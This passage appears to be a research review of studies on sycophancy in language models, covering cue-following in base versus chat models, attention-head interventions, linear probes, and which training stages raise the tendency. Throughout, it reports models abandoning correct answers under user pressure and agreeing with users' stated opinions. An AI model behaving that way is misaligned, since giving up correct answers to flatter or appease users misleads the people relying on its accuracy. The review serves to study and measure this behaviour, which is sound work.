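Gupta, Zhang and Jin also looked for which parts of a model make it follow a cue. They ran a chat model on a cued prompt, replaced one attention head's output at the last token with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and checked whether the right answer came back. In three of five models, replacing the outputs of the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switches away from the right answer across four kinds of cue. Replacing those of eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

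To find out whether post-training had built the behavior into these heads, they took the weights that determine what a head attends to and what it writes to the residual stream, and copied them from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B into Tulu 3, a chat model made from it. The chat model gave in on 80% of the test prompts before the change and 81% to 82% after. The heads therefore work without post-trained weights, though their input still came from layers that post-training had changed.

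Very little training can make a base model follow cues in the chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues, Llama's base model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of prompts that had misled Meta's chat model. The rate was 80% for Tulu 3 after its full supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81% to 91%. The fine-tuned models also answered fewer questions correctly without a cue, about half compared with 73%, so some of these choices may reflect ordinary errors more than the cue's influence. Still, on prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option about as much in the model fine-tuned on 200 examples as in the fully fine-tuned one.

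The assistant training data contained no examples of flattery or agreement. Training the model to answer as an assistant was enough to carry over a tendency that the base model already showed in plain text.

The same paper contains the most direct test of linear separability for this behavior. For each of six base models and their chat versions, the researchers built a direction from prompts on which that model itself gave in or held firm, then tested it on different questions. The AUC was between 0.60 and 0.87 across the 12 models, so base models do carry a linear signal of whether they are about to give in. It is less clear how much of that signal concerns the cue, because a model's confidence in its answer without the cue already predicted the outcome with an average AUC of 0.69.

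### Moving an answer and holding it firmly

A model may resist a suggestion because the suggestion hardly affects it, or because it was so sure of its answer that a large effect made no difference. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, a lineage being a base model and the models trained from it in turn. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer letters and defined:

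gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The gap is how much more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested answer when the prompt contains no suggestion. The push is how much adding the suggestion reduces that gap. The model's answer flips when the suggested answer becomes the most probable, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

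Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested answer 0.30, a log-probability gap of log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. Another model gives them 0.95 and 0.02, a gap of 3.86. If a suggestion reduces each gap by 1.0, the first model's gap falls to −0.31 and its answer flips. The second model's gap falls to 2.86 and it keeps its answer. A flip rate would make the second model look more resistant, although the suggestion moved both equally.

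Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, turning models of the first kind into models of the second, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. As a result, when a user's suggestion came before the question, chat models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much. This agrees with the plain-text results for three of the four models in the table. A low flip rate is not necessarily good, because a large lead makes a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when corrected, as well as a right answer when given bad advice.

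Yao and colleagues also ran every model in both formats, and found that the chat template neither created nor removed the effect. This seems to contradict the finding that most base models can barely answer in the chat format. The difference is probably that Yao and colleagues began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural continuation. Gupta, Zhang and Jin ended only their plain-text prompts with such a marker. In the chat format, their base models may have lacked a cue to answer rather than the ability to read the template.

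### Base models already rank their sources

The suggestions in this study varied in speaker and strength, from "I think the answer might be B" to a professor who insists on it. Every base model already responded more to some suggestions than to others, mostly in the same order as its chat version. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across five pairs of base and chat models and four datasets, both models in a pair responded more to the same suggestion in 196 of 200 cases.

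They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. The evidence for this is good, but much of the deference has little to do with the user. Merely mentioning B, in the sentence "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer is B. In the base models, a statement from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this mention. A professor's statement or the user's own opinion added roughly one unit to the log-odds of the suggested answer, multiplying its odds by about 2.7.

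This fits the suggestion in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that part of what looks like deference is a tendency to update on anything in the prompt. Base models mostly show this general tendency, but they also give some extra weight to a plausible source. Post-training raised that extra weight to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it almost unchanged in the models made from Llama-3.1. So sycophancy specifically toward the user seems to depend on how a model is post-trained.

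### Objections after the model has answered

The results differ when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," an objection with no argument and no alternative answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the model's lead. Only three base models could be compared, because OLMo-2's stopped answering with a letter. These three dropped at most 20% of their answers in each fifth, except that Qwen dropped more in the two fifths with the smallest leads. All three dropped almost none in the fifth with the largest leads.

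The released chat models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. The models already behaved this way after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then reduced the behavior in Tulu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2.

When the user replied with a wrong answer ("I think the answer is B"), the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question swayed them on only 12% to 52%. In several of these models, how firmly they had held their original answer barely affected whether they switched, so it is hard to say they were weighing evidence. Mistral's base model ignored the user when it held its answer firmly, while Llama's switched about half the time regardless of how firmly it held its answer.

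Two other studies also found that base models give in during conversations. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used 240 moral scenarios, and the researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict on each. In one scenario, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The assistant judges this either wrong or acceptable, the user pushes back, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers ran every scenario with both first verdicts and subtracted the changes that occurred after a neutral remark instead of pushback.

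The study tracked 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, and in most lineages capitulation was present before post-training. In the base version of OLMo-3-7B, a user's opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.54. Of that increase, 0.42 comes from movement toward whichever verdict the user stated, and 0.12 from a weaker hold on the earlier answer. Most of this model's "capitulation" to a stated opinion is therefore deference to a claim, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models.

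The effect of an opposing opinion in OLMo-3-7B jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late pretraining stage, when its developers introduced text containing instructions. The effect of bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later. Sycophancy that appears before post-training in a model like this may therefore come from instruction text rather than ordinary web text. Apertus-8B stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only with supervised fine-tuning, although its pretraining data also included some instruction-style text.

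The other study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), tested SmolLM3-3B, OLMo-3-7B and Tulu 3 at each released stage of training. The base models abandoned correct answers to medical and mathematical questions in 59% to 78% of trials. However, the challenges argued for a particular wrong answer, often with invented evidence or citations, and half of them came before the question instead of after an answer. The study also had no neutral reply for comparison, so it counted a base model that changed its answer for no reason as sycophantic.

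Given these differences, the studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Base models follow claims, including claims that come after an answer. The studies disagree about how much bare objections affect base models. Yao and colleagues found little effect, but they also cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped about half of their answers. The size of the effect may depend on how much instruction text the base model has seen.

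### Which stage is responsible?

Many researchers have blamed preference optimization for sycophancy, because human raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Yang and colleagues checked this explanation against three benchmarks. The first is the test of abandoned answers. The second measures agreement with a user's stated political, philosophical or research opinions, and the third measures "social" sycophancy in open-ended advice. The table gives the range of scores across the three models, in percent.

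| Benchmark | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | 59.0–78.4 | 50.9–60.5 | 45.1–63.8 | 42.6–67.9 |
| Opinions | 71.4–72.1 | 79.6–91.8 | 81.8–92.0 | 91.7–93.5 |
| Social | 41.2–52.9 | 74.5–83.9 | 73.7–87.9 | 74.0–86.8 |

Preference optimization raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues stress that the score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. For opinions, that percentage overstates how much of the sycophancy was already present, because a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Measured from that baseline, OLMo-3-7B had only 68% of its final sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning. But most of the rest came from later reinforcement learning, which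 added 11.7 points, so preference optimization still played a small part.

Supervised fine-tuning sharply increased two of the three components of social sycophancy: comforting the user and avoiding direct advice. The third, accepting the assumptions in a user's question, was already common in the base models. Text that follows a question usually takes the question's assumptions for granted, whereas comforting the person who asked is more typical of assistants.

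Studies of how sycophancy changes across training stages partly agree, and no single stage accounts for all of it. In OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues found the largest change at supervised fine-tuning, when the rate of giving in rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. Some of that increase must come from learning to answer in the chat format. The sycophancy direction at that stage already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final model's. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that the final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, usually by a modest amount.

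### Does the base model predict the chat model?

Huang and Cai's result is the most relevant for a developer hoping to learn something from a base model. They asked whether an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model gives in on, rather than how much it gives in overall. The distinction matters because chat models made from the same base model can differ widely in how much they give in. In the peanut scenario, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's chat model, although both were made from Llama-3.1-8B.

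To measure prediction, they first predicted the finished model's response to pressure on each question from the earlier checkpoint's answers *without* pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own response to pressure and calculated how much the error shrank on questions they had held out:

I = 1 − (squared error with both) / (squared error with the unpressured answers only)

If the unpressured answers leave an error of 100 and adding the response to pressure reduces it to 97, I is 0.03. Across 29 lineages, the base models had a median I of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31. In the OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 models, I ranged from 0.39 to 0.89 in checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 in those after preference optimization.

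Huang and Cai improved the prediction slightly by adding a linear readout of the base model's residual stream, which removed a further 7% of the error for OLMo-3-7B and 17% to 18% for OLMo-3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this improvement is not specific to the base model, since activations from unrelated models also removed up to about 3% to 11%. Like Gupta and colleagues in their test with borrowed labels, Huang and Cai looked for the finished model's weak spots in the base model's activations and found only slight evidence of them. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels that base models can read, so the chat format can't be the only reason for the weak result.

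Five versions of OLMo-3-7B were an exception. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these, the base model's responses gave values of I between 0.33 and 0.94. Base models evidently have their own weak spots, which can survive some kinds of later training, but the usual post-training replaces them with others. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that one base model ended up with different refusal directions depending on the training method.

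### Whether there is one direction to look for

A probe for sycophancy in a base model would be more useful if every form of sycophancy shared a direction. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this in two chat models with two forms. In factual sycophancy, the assistant has corrected a false claim and then accepts it when the user insists. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant has taken a neutral position and then adopts the user's view. They trained probes on one form and tested them on both:

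| Tested on | Gemma, trained on factual | Gemma, trained on opinion | Llama, trained on factual | Llama, trained on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two forms pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.84), and each vector changed both behaviors about equally. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on its own form. The high AUCs on the diagonal are less impressive because Baez and colleagues read the activations after the model had written its reply. A classifier given only the text of the reply could probably also tell whether the model agreed with the user.

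The models split the same way on how similar the directions for different cues are. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, Gupta and colleagues found cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 among four of the directions. In Llama's chat version, only one of the same six pairs had a cosine above 0.10, and the directions for a user's suggestion and an invented earlier answer were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25. This is compatible with the finding that the same few attention heads handle several cues, since one head can write different information depending on what it attends to.

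Neither study compared the forms of sycophancy in base models. But if the forms can be this distinct in post-trained models, a probe that detects one of them in a base model can't be used to test for the others.

### The form that a base model separates

Of the forms of sycophancy, deference to an answer the user states has the best evidence of coming from pretraining. Base models show this deference, and they rank the sources of an answer much as their chat models do. They also contain a linear signal for it that the difficulty of the question doesn't explain (an AUC of 0.70 with the stated answer and 0.54 without). However, this signal is much weaker than those for truth, and a good part of the behavior is a response to any mention of an option.

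For the other cues, the near-zero differences are weak evidence that the base model lacks the distinction, because most of the base models could barely answer the prompts. The test would be easy to repeat in plain text, with each base model's own answer switches as the labels. Llama's base model would supply plenty of examples, because it switches its answer on three-quarters of the questions it would otherwise get right. The same difficulty control would show how much of the AUC of 0.60 to 0.87 reflects the cue.

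Giving in when a user objects without giving a reason is the form of sycophancy most like what people dislike in chatbots, and there is no evidence that it is linearly separable in base models. Several base models rarely give in this way, and nobody has probed those that do. A developer could perhaps learn from a base model how strongly the chatbot trained from it will respond to a claim in the prompt. But later training seems to mostly determine how readily the chatbot will back down when a user merely sounds doubtful, and on which questions.
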